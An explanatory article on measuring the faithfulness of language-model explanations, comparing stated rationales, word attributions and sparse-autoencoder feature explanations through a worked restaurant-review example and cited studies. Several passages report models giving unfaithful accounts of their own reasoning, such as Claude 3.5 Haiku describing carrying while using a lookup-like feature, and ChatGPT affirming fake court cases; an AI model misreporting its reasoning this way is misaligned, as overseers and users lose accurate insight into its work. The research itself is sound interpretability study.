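# Shared faithfulness metrics for internal-feature explanations and stated rationales

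## The explanations being compared and what faithfulness means

A language model turns text into an answer through a series of numerical operations, and the answer alone does not show which input words or operations determined it. Researchers can explain an answer by asking the model to write down its reasons, calculating how much each input word contributed, or looking for recognisable patterns in the numbers inside the network. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what produced the answer. Each kind of explanation has its own tests, many of which produce a score called "faithfulness". Whether two of these scores can be compared depends on what each test does.

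Take an invented example. A language model that sorts restaurant reviews reads "We waited an hour and nobody apologised, though the soup was good" and labels it negative, with a probability of 0.95. Three explanations of that decision might look like this:

| Type | Explanation of the label | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rationale | "The review is negative because the service was slow." | Text that the model writes |
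| Input attribution | *waited*, *hour* | Scores for the words of the review |
| Internal-feature explanation | "complaint about delay", "contrast" | Labelled directions in the model's activations |

All three explanations could be accurate at once, although they refer to different things. The review contains the words *waited* and *hour*, which a tester can delete, but not the words "slow service". "Contrast" probably relates to the word *though*, which expresses no opinion about the restaurant. None of the three mentions the missing apology, which many readers would count against the restaurant.

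### Stated rationales

Getting a stated rationale takes only a prompt. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked models questions about a passage and collected post-hoc explanations, in which the model answered and then gave a short justification, and chains of thought, in which it reasoned step by step before answering. In the review example, a post-hoc explanation would read "Negative. The service was slow", while a chain of thought might read "The customer waited an hour and got no apology. The soup was good, but the complaint outweighs it. Negative."

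A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token it has written becomes input for the next. Only reasons written before the answer can therefore influence it, and even those may not. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that is settled before the chain of thought begins. One way to look for such cases is to replace the chain with ellipses or a misleading chain and count how often the answer changes.

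A stated rationale can also leave out part of the method. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model's internal features showed ordinary addition alongside something like a lookup table, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, but didn't mention the lookup table. Barez and colleagues class this kind of failure as incomplete rather than false, which seems too lenient if the model did no carrying. They also discuss it as a failure of chain of thought, although the model's description was a post-hoc explanation, given after it had done the sum.

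### Input attributions

An input attribution gives each word or sentence a score for its contribution to the output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets on which people had marked the supporting evidence, compared several ways of calculating these scores. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to a very small change in the numbers that represent a word. LIME doesn't use the model's internals. It runs the model many times on altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. If the probability of "negative" fell most in the copies of the review that lacked *waited* and *hour*, those two words would get the highest scores.

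A list of scores is awkward to compare with a sentence, so some researchers verbalise it. Hong and Roth put the top-ranked words or sentences into a fixed template, which for the review would give "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are *waited* and *hour*." They also told a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite the same evidence more fluently without adding anything. The result can look just like a stated rationale, but its content comes from experiments on the input, and the model that labelled the review did not write it.

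### Internal-feature explanations

Inside the network, each token exists at each layer as a long list of numbers, its activation vector. The single entries of this vector, the neurons, are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector in other terms. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the decomposition as

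x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the activation vector, each v is a direction the SAE has learned (a feature), each f is the strength of that feature on this token, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. Training penalises both a large ε and the use of many features at once. Their dictionaries held 64 features for every dimension of the activation vector, and ε still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. An explanation that lists only features omits ε.

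Training does not name the directions it produces, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated the naming in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model over ten million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature was active and asked for a short description of the pattern. They then gave the description to a scoring model, which had to distinguish new excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that do not. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds counterexamples at the naming stage, using ten documents that activate the feature and ten that do not.

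A label obtained in this way is a guess that further text can refute. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. If the feature labelled "complaint about delay" were also active on "we waited for the sunset", the label would be wrong even if the feature had a large effect on the decision. The pattern in the input may also be the wrong thing to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

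The last step is to select the features that mattered for one decision. An analyst could pick those whose activity goes along with negative labels over many reviews. Marks and colleagues instead estimate what would happen without the feature. Let m be the output of interest, for example the log-probability of "negative" minus that of "positive". The indirect effect of a feature on a single input is then

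IE = m(with f set to 0) − m(unchanged)

A large negative value for "complaint about delay" would mean the feature had pushed the model towards "negative". Running the model again for every feature takes a lot of compute, so the effect is approximated from gradients, which give estimates for many features at once.

The two ways of selecting features can disagree badly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, had Gemma-2-9B complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the feature ranked first by association to zero hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, but the overall results show the same pattern. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradient estimates correctly predicted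 the direction of the effect for 91–97% of the single-feature removals that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from association. The association predictions were worse than chance, perhaps because the method used only the final token and so predicted no change for features active only earlier in the text.

How an analyst chose the features limits what the explanation can show. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature may predict sentiment, be usable for steering the sentiment of a model's output, or carry the model's own decision about sentiment, and that each of these needs a different test. Explaining the restaurant label with features means claiming that they carry the model's decision, and their association with sentiment across other reviews is weak evidence for that.

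### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. "The service was slow" is highly plausible because a person would have said it about that review, and it would be just as plausible if the model had in fact reacted to the word *nobody*. In the paper's own example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

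They conclude that human ratings should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also exclude human-marked correct answers, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Improved user performance is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

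Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. A determined critic can therefore nearly always find a counterexample to a method. If methods can only be judged "faithful" or "not faithful", they will all be judged "not faithful", which does not help in choosing between them. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Their argument is about methods applied to many inputs, so an explanation of one particular decision could still omit nothing important. Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree makes it meaningful to call one method more faithful than another, but it does not provide a unit of measurement, and they did not propose a formula.

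Barez and colleagues give a more demanding definition, for chains of thought in particular. A faithful explanation is a correct simplified causal model of the computation, and it has to meet four requirements:

- Each step is causally relevant. If one can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is idle.
- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning. A model that copies a wrong total from a hint in the prompt, and presents it as the result of its own sum, fails here.
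- The account is complete, in that it includes all the critical causes. It need not describe every internal operation.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the subject, such as logic or law.

The last requirement, soundness, fits poorly with the others. If the model had labelled the review negative because it had learned to associate soup with bad reviews, an explanation that reported this would be faithful even though its reasoning would be unsound. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly necessary, because a model can itself reason badly, but they still call the four requirements jointly necessary. Soundness is better left out when comparing explanations of different types.

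Their definition also requires an explanation to describe correctly how the causes relate to one another. A list such as *waited*, *hour* cannot do this, even if its scores are accurate. The two feature labels cannot either, unless the analyst adds what "contrast" did, for example that it reduced the influence of the praise for the soup.

### The four choices in a faithfulness test

A model's reasoning cannot be inspected directly, so most tests change something and record what follows. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods share this pattern and differ in how they remove part of the input, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise each part's influence. Tests of explanations vary in a similar way, so interpreting a score requires knowing what counts as evidence, how the tester changes it, which output the tester reads,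 and which baseline the result is compared with.

| Choice | Deleting words (DeYoung and colleagues) | Ablating features (Marks and colleagues) | Simulation (Hong and Roth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The highest-scoring tokens | A selected set of features and error terms | The text of the explanation |
| Change | Delete these tokens, or keep only these | Set everything outside the set to its average value | Show the explanation to a predictor, or withhold it |
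| Output | The model's probability for its original label | A measure of the model's preference between answers | The predictor's accuracy in guessing the model's answer to another question |
| Baseline | Tokens in random order | The model with everything set to average | The predictor without an explanation |

In the restaurant example, the first choice is already difficult. *Waited* and *hour* are pieces of the input, and "complaint about delay" is a direction in the activations. The stated rationale, "The service was slow", is neither, so someone has to decide which words or features it refers to before removing them. The score then also depends on that decision.

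Deleting words leaves a broken sentence, and the model may react to the damage as well as to the missing information. Editing features also has side effects. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that some experiments replace the whole activation with the edited SAE reconstruction. This discards the error term, so the measured effect mixes the edit with the SAE's inaccuracy. Keeping the original activation and adding only the difference made by the edit avoids the problem. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each token, add another complication. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), an intervention can push a feature across the cut-off, making its strength jump. Editing one feature may therefore switch others on or off.

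How the output is measured matters just as much. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) lists three measures of the effect of removing a feature: whether the label flips, how much accuracy changes, and how much the probabilities change. Suppose that removing the feature "complaint about delay" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.60. The label stays the same, so the first measure is zero, but the probability has changed by 0.35. The result also depends on which reviews are included in the average. If the feature is active in 2% of reviews and has the same effect in each, its average effect is 0.35 over those reviews and 0.007 over all reviews. The paper reports both averages because the second makes a rare but powerful feature look negligible.

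The baseline is the drop in probability that counts as no effect. Suppose deleting *waited* and *hour* lowered the probability by 0.35, the same drop as setting the feature to zero. Deleting any two words from such a short review might lower it by 0.30, while setting a randomly chosen active feature to zero might lower it by 0.01. Subtracting these baselines would leave 0.34 for the feature and 0.05 for the words, although the raw drops are equal. This comparison still assumes that deleting two random words disturbs the model as much as setting one random feature to zero, which the subtraction does not establish.

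## Arguments for and against a single scale

The argument for a single scale is that a good explanation of a model should help readers predict its outputs, whether the explanation is a sentence, a list of words or a set of labelled features. Any explanation can therefore be treated as a simpler stand-in for the model and scored by how accurately it predicts the model's outputs. The argument against is that stated rationales and internal-feature explanations come from different processes and may answer different questions, so a single number would hide those differences.

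### Explanations as stand-ins for the model

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) contains a simple score of this kind, for cases where the explanation is itself a small model that imitates the original around one input. Its F-score is the share of nearby inputs on which the small model gives the same output as the original, or an output within a margin that the user chooses. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, write the general form as

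Faith(E; d, s) = ∫ d(φ(X), s(E(X))) dX

Here φ(X) is the model's output on the input X, and E(X) is the explanation. The surrogate s turns the explanation into a predicted output, d is the distance between the two outputs, and the integral adds up this distance over all inputs, so lower values are better. The formula doesn't specify the form of E(X). Kumar and Ahuja explain vision models by concepts, which are directions in the activations, much as SAE features are. For a stated rationale, s could be a person or a language model that reads the text and guesses the output, as in the Normalized Simulatability Gain measure.

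An evaluator still has to choose s and d, and a bad choice makes the score useless. Kumar and Ahuja showed this by taking an explanation that should get a perfect score and randomising parts of it. C-SHAP-Eval, an older evaluator, trains a network with a million parameters to predict the output from the explanation. In one version, its prediction matched the model's top class for 9% of inputs when the explanation was perfect and for 97.6% when the explanation was entirely random, presumably because such a large network can learn the outputs from almost anything. Another evaluator, ICE-Eval, still gave a perfect score after Kumar and Ahuja randomised the importance of every concept, because its surrogate doesn't use the importances.

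One proposed surrogate has no learned parameters. It multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and sums the results. With random importances, its prediction still matched the model's top class for 97.5% of inputs, but its rank correlation with the model's outputs fell from 1.00 to 0.13. A test that recorded only the top label, as simulation tests of stated rationales often do, would have missed most of this drop.

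Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be as simple as possible because it represents the mental work of getting from the explanation to the prediction. This requirement puts stated rationales at a disadvantage. A weighted sum can turn feature strengths into a prediction, but making a prediction from "The service was slow" requires a reader who knows English, and such a reader also knows a lot about restaurant reviews. Subtracting the reader's accuracy without the explanation partly corrects for this knowledge. An evaluator could also give the same reader both explanations in words, but this would discard the feature strengths.

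The usual quality measure for SAEs, how closely they reproduce the model's activations, doesn't fit on this scale. Kumar and Ahuja note in the supplement to their paper that no clear rule converts an error in the activations into an error in the model's prediction.

### Comparing distortions

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) propose a criterion called Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF) in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*. A disturbance distorts both what the model computes and the explanation, and GEF measures how well the two distortions align. They intend it to replace the many separate tests that each use their own kind of disturbance.

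Suppose three disturbances change the review classifier's probability of "negative" by 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40. A faithful explanation should hardly change in the first case and change most in the last. A rationale that read "The service was slow" all three times would score poorly, however sensible it sounded, and so would an attribution that reshuffled its top words after the smallest disturbance.

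Comparing such changes fairly requires a suitable measure of distance. Because a neural network is non-linear, two disturbances that look equally large can have very different effects on its function. Hedström and colleagues criticise existing tests for ignoring the geometry that the model has learned, and they use differential geometry to account for it. Their evaluator needs no threshold. They ran it on language, vision and tabular tasks and included both SAEs and language models used as post-hoc explainers, so one criterion covers both features and generated explanations. However, a language model used as a post-hoc explainer usually explains another model's predictions, which is a different task from stating its own reasons.

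Any measure of distortion also needs a distance between two explanations. An evaluator can subtract one set of attributions or feature strengths from another, but sentences are harder to compare. "The service was slow" and "They waited too long" share no words but mean nearly the same thing, while adding "not" to either one reverses its meaning. An evaluator could convert each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning, or ask the explainer for importance scores, but the distance would then depend partly on how the sentences were turned into numbers.

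A more basic limit is that a score based only on the sizes of distortions can't show that the words attached to the features are correct, though it can show that an explanation responds to the right changes. If someone swapped the labels "complaint about delay" and "mention of food" throughout, every explanation would be wrong, but the feature strengths, and hence the distances between explanations, would stay the same.

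### The value of an explanation for decisions

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure how much an explanation improves someone's decisions instead of comparing the explanation with the model. In their framework, a decision problem consists of an unknown state of the world, a set of possible actions, a utility for each pair of action and state, and a probability distribution over the state and the available information.

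For example, a developer might have to decide whether the review classifier has learned to treat the word *soup* as negative. If developers decide correctly 50% of the time without an explanation, 52% with a stated rationale and 70% with a list of features, the rationale scores 0.02 and the list scores 0.20. Both scores are in the same unit, and neither explanation had to be converted to another form.

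Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values, two of which refer to an ideal agent who knows all the relevant probabilities and always takes the best action:

| Value | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | What an ideal agent gains from the full input X over knowing only the base rates |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | What an ideal agent gains from the input over knowing only A, the decisions people make without the explanation |
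| Behavioural | B(with) − B(without) | How much better real people do when they have the explanation |

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the decision problem. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has both. Such explanations can help people only because people don't extract everything the input contains. If the theoretic value is low, researchers can therefore tell before running a study that no explanation will help much with the task.

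One experiment tested SAE features using two transformers trained on a dataset of online comments, one with toxic comments and one without. Qwen3-14B, a language model, simulated users who saw a comment with the most important SAE features and had to judge whether the transformer's training data had included toxic comments. Showing one or two features did not improve accuracy on average. Three features raised it by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04. An ideal agent would have got almost all of the available value from three features, so the simulated users left much of the information unused.

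The proof about ideal agents assumes that the explanation is a function of the input and the prediction, so it doesn't seem to cover this experiment, where the same comment can produce different features in the two models. The features therefore carry information about the models' training that the comment lacks. Internal features should do well on this kind of question, which makes the small gains more disappointing. Guo, Ustun and Hullman didn't test stated rationales on this question.

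Decision value is a common scale, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. In an earlier study that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed, people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Highlights from LIME raised their accuracy by 0.10, and highlights on random words raised it by 0.07, with overlapping confidence intervals (0.07 to 0.13 and 0.03 to 0.10). Random highlights contain no information about the model, so this is a real case similar to the misleading but helpful highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. Guo, Ustun and Hullman regard faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding.

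The values also depend heavily on the task. In a second study, where people classified the sentiment of book and beer reviews, the effects of four types of explanation ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. A ranking of explanations by decision value is specific to the decision and the group of users.

### Agreement and validity

A definition by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, stays closer to the model. They work at the company Guide Labs and trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet their own conditions. For an attribution to be faithful, it has to satisfy two of them:

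- **Agreement.** The attribution predicts what will happen when someone intervenes on the model: |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ. Here Δℓ is the observed change in the logit (the model's raw score for an output token), Δ̂ℓ is the change predicted from the attribution alone, without running the altered model, and ξ is a tolerance.
- **Validity.** Training has prepared the model for the altered state. Replacing a word with a mask token is valid if the model saw masked text in training. If it never did, its response shows how it handles strange input and may say little about the word.

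Madsen and colleagues criticize both internal-feature explanations and stated rationales by this standard. In their view, SAEs violate agreement because reconstructing activations well doesn't give a feature a causal role. Chain of thought violates it because nothing in training ties the text to the computation, and methods that delete or replace words violate validity. These verdicts are harsher than their own argument supports, since they also write that each such method can succeed in principle and that standard practice merely fails to guarantee it. One can measure whether a particular explanation agrees with interventions.

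For internal features, agreement depends on which part of a feature's explanation is used to predict its effect. The gradient estimates that Guo, Li and Chen tested usually got the direction of the effect right, but agreement also requires the right size. Labels are less reliable than gradients. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, point out that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on the output. An analyst who predicted the effect of the "complaint about delay" feature from its label could be wrong even if the label fitted every text that activates the feature.

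Validity is also uncertain for features. Setting an SAE feature to zero may create a combination of feature values that the model never produces, even though zero is an ordinary value for a single feature, since most features are inactive on most tokens. An example is a complaint about an hour's wait with the "complaint about delay" feature switched off. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests partly because a highly non-linear model behaves unpredictably in such states.

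An agreement score obtained on familiar text may not carry over to other text, because the SAE may not suit it. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested transcoders, a close relative of SAEs, on texts unlike those used to train them. With an unadapted transcoder on GPT-2 Small, a normalised comprehensiveness score was 1.02 under a shift in time, 1.03 under a shift in subject and 0.74 on an adversarial dataset.

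With stated rationales, by contrast, valid interventions are easy to find but agreement is hard to measure. A tester can change "an hour" to "five minutes" and still have an ordinary review. But the rationale "The service was slow" contains no number. It implies that faster service should make "negative" less likely, but not whether the logit should fall by 0.5 or by 5. A tester can still check the direction of the change, or whether the label flips, and can hold the features to the same coarse standard. Both kinds of explanation would then share a scale, but the features would get no credit for their more precise predictions.

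Madsen and colleagues add further conditions for a model to be interpretable by design. They separate causal faithfulness, which concerns the effect of an internal variable, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns the human description of it. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. An attribution can correctly predict the effect of changing this variable even though the label is incomplete. A post-hoc rationale has no internal variable attached to it, so only its description can be tested. A single score for both types of explanation has to combine the causal and semantic faithfulness of the feature explanation, and the definition gives no weights for doing so.

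### A stated rationale as a fresh run

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models' explanations of their own answers should not be compared with internal-feature explanations. Producing an explanation at a user's request is "simply another execution of the language model". The model responds to a new request without examining how it arrived at its answer. An explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, parameters or activations behind the answer. If the model can't access this information while it writes, the text can't reflect it.

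Sarkar calls stated rationales "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to explain, and contrasts them with "mechanismal" explanations, which represent facts about the mechanism. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer but still doesn't ground the explanation in the computation.

The condition about access is too strong for transformers. When a transformer writes an explanation in the same conversation, it attends to stored activations from the earlier tokens, so it can still use some of the numbers behind the answer. But ordinary training doesn't require the model to report them accurately. The argument therefore shows that a link between a stated rationale and the earlier computation isn't guaranteed, not that one is impossible. It applies least well to a chain of thought, which comes before the answer.

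Coming from a fresh run of the model also does not by itself disqualify an explanation. Sarkar counts LIME as mechanismal, even though LIME relies on further runs of the model. The difference is that LIME's designers specified how those runs relate to the original one, and nobody has done this for stated rationales.

A text with no link to a model's computation could still predict the model's behavior well, just as a colleague can predict someone's decisions without access to their thoughts. Sarkar mentions one study in which attributions written by a language model performed about as well as LIME, and several in which models misrepresented the reasons for their outputs. The argument that stated rationales lack such a link gives reason to expect low scores from them and to distrust high scores outside the test conditions, but the scores can still be calculated.

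Sarkar's position favours some exoplanations when explanations are scored by decision value. Users mostly want to know whether an output is correct and how to fix it, so someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula gets more from an explanation of the formula than from an account of the network that wrote it. An exoplanation can also have negative decision value. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who cited nonexistent court cases that ChatGPT had given them. When they asked it whether the cases were real, it confidently said yes.

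### Causes and reasons

Even a rationale perfectly linked to the computation might be about something other than the computation. An internal-feature explanation describes what the computation used, while a stated rationale often gives a reason that supports the answer. "The service was slow" is a good reason to call a restaurant review negative, whatever the model reacted to. A feature doesn't justify the label it causes. A "complaint about delay" feature, for example, may have caused the label even though it was active by mistake.

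In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability to be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and yield testable predictions. A rationale such as "The service was slow" refers to nothing inside the network, so it would be excluded from the comparison and get no score. A bare list of features would probably be excluded too, because it traces no causal chain.

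Ayonrinde and Jaburi favor judging valid explanations by several criteria rather than one. The criteria come from four accounts of scientific explanation and include accuracy, simplicity, unification (connecting separate observations) and fruitfulness (success on data that was not available when someone devised the explanation). An explanation can do better than another on one criterion and worse on a different one, but they don't say how much simplicity is worth a given loss of accuracy.

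Part of the framework nevertheless works like a single score. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data given the explanation and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. The first term is the stand-in view in another form, and it applies to anything from which one can derive probabilities for the model's outputs. The second resembles Kumar and Ahuja's demand for simplicity, except that it penalises a complex explanation and they penalise a complex surrogate.

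A rationale can also be compared statement by statement. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for relating explanation methods, treats each new statement in a generated rationale as a candidate claim that needs evidence from elsewhere, such as tests of the model's behaviour. "The service was slow" would become the hypothesis that the description of slow service made the label more likely to be negative, which an experiment on the input can refute. The score then doesn't measure how well the rationale justifies the label, so a low score wouldn't mean that the reason was a bad one.

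Some settings determine which question an explanation has to answer. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses the notices that US creditors must send to rejected loan applicants. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and must not leave out a principal one. A good reason for refusing the loan would be unacceptable in the notice if the creditor's model hadn't used it. The creditor doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice doesn't have to give a causal chain.

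### What a common scale would measure

Choosing the causal question still doesn't produce a unique scale. Shanklin and colleagues examined tests of attributions and of selected words, and found that pairs of tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The restaurant review, which the model labels negative with a probability of 0.95, can illustrate how this happens (the numbers are invented):

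| Words named by the explanation | Probability of "negative" without them | Probability of "negative" with only them |
|---|---|---|
| *nobody*, *apologised* | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| *though* | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Deleting *nobody* and *apologised* changes the prediction little, because the text still mentions the hour's wait. Deleting *though* changes it more, because the praise for the soup then carries more weight. Comprehensiveness, the drop after deletion (higher is better), is 0.05 for the first explanation and 0.35 for the second. Sufficiency, the drop when only the named words remain (lower is better), is 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second. *Though* is therefore the better explanation on comprehensiveness and the worse one on sufficiency. A list of words doesn't specify whether the prediction depends on them or whether they are enough to produce it, so the tester has to decide which to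 measure.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight such tests in a common form:

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

In this formula, e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score for its original output. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs the tester compares with x, ℓ assesses the model's response to each, and A combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. They conclude that the tests all treat faithfulness as the accuracy of a claim about the model's behaviour, but differ in which claim they check. A common formula therefore doesn't make the numbers comparable, but a score is meaningful once someone has chosen ν, ℓ and A for a purpose. The formula covers only changes to the input, so it excludes ablating a feature inside the network.

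A faithfulness score can depend as much on how the tester alters the input as on the explanation. *ICE* (2026) evaluated seven language models with two attribution methods and found that changing the intervention shifted faithfulness scores by up to 44 percentage points. Deleting words typically gave higher scores than the alternative intervention on short texts and lower scores on long ones. *ICE* recommends comparing results across interventions rather than reporting a single score.

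Despite these objections, a single scale could compare a stated rationale with an internal-feature explanation by measuring how much each helps a reader predict the model's outputs after changes. The outputs, the changes and the kind of reader would have to be the same for both. Some researchers would not call this faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), cited in *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025), hold that existing tests of stated rationales measure only self-consistency.

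The choice of changes can decide the result of the comparison. In the earlier example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, one reader might learn the model's own account, digit-by-digit addition, while another learns about the features for approximate size and the lookup table. Both will predict 95, and they will agree on every other sum that the model gets right. A test of only such sums would score the two accounts equally, although they describe different computations. Sums that the model gets wrong might separate the accounts, because the two methods probably lead to different mistakes. Switching off the feature for a number near 60 would separate them, since the digit-by-digit account gives no basis for predicting the effect. But a test of only such ablations would exclude nearly every stated rationale, including those that let readers predict the model's answers very well.

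## Deletion tests on the input text

A tester can delete the words that an explanation names, or keep only those words, and run the model again. The scores for these tests, comprehensiveness for deleting the words and sufficiency for keeping only them, come from the ERASER benchmark. DeYoung and colleagues offered these scores as a starting point and said the best way to measure faithfulness was an open question.

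### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let m(x)ⱼ be the model's probability for the label j that it predicted for the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation names. The two scores are

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

where x \ r is the text without the named words. Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the words that supposedly drove its prediction.

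Suppose another classifier labels the restaurant review negative with a probability of 0.90, and an explanation names *waited* and *hour*. Without these words, the review reads "We an and nobody apologised, though the soup was good", and the probability falls to 0.30. With only "waited hour" as input, the probability is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the explanation does well on both.

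An input attribution scores every word, so the tester also has to decide how many of the top words to delete. One option in ERASER is the average length of the evidence that people marked in the same dataset. The other is to average over several deletion sizes, namely the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

average comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σₖ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ rₖ)ⱼ], for k from 0 to |B|

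|B| is the number of deletion sizes, five here, and rₖ contains the top words up to size k. The term for k = 0 appears to mean no deletion, which adds nothing to the sum. Sufficiency has the same form, with rₖ kept instead of deleted.

The review has twelve words. If the tester rounds down, the 1% and 5% sizes delete nothing, and the others delete one, two and six words. Suppose these deletions lower the probability to 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10. The drops are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80, and their sum divided by six is about 0.27. The same word ranking therefore scores 0.60 with a cut-off at two words and 0.27 on average. This matters in practice because the film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens and the sentence pairs in its e-SNLI dataset average 16.

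DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, gradients and attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each token when it processes the text. They also ranked the words at random as a baseline. The averaged scores for two of the seven datasets were:

| Ranking of words | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
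| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME had the best result on both scores in both datasets. But its sufficiency on e-SNLI (0.389) is worse than that of random words on film reviews (0.330), so raw scores from different datasets are not comparable, even with the same formula and attribution method. Compared with random words, LIME improved sufficiency by 0.237 on the reviews and by 0.098 on e-SNLI.

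On the film reviews, attention weights matched the evidence people had marked more closely than LIME did, which made them the more plausible explanation. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, so it was more faithful by this test.

### From a rationale to words in the input

Two of the ERASER datasets also contain explanations that people wrote in their own words, but DeYoung and colleagues kept only the highlighted passages. Free-text explanations are hard to use with the formulas, which require r to be part of x. The only words that "The service was slow" shares with the restaurant review are *the* and *was*, both from the clause about the soup, so deleting them would not test the rationale.

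The rationale must therefore be matched to words in the review. A person or a second language model could match "slow" to *waited* and *hour*, or the explained model could name the words itself. If the score is low, the rationale may be unfaithful or the matching may be bad.

The translation also discards what the rationale says about the words. "The long wait counts against the restaurant" and "The long wait shows how popular the restaurant is" both select *waited* and *hour*. Both would get a comprehensiveness of 0.60, although the second suggests that the wait made the review more positive. Some rationales lose even more:

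| The rationale cites | Example | Words to delete | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | "An hour is longer than diners expect to wait." | *an*, *hour* | Whether the model used any expectation about waiting times |
| A relation | "The poor service outweighs the good soup." | *waited*, *hour*, *nobody*, *apologised*, *soup*, *good* | Which of the two counted for more |
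| An absence | "The customer doesn't promise to come back." | None | The whole claim |

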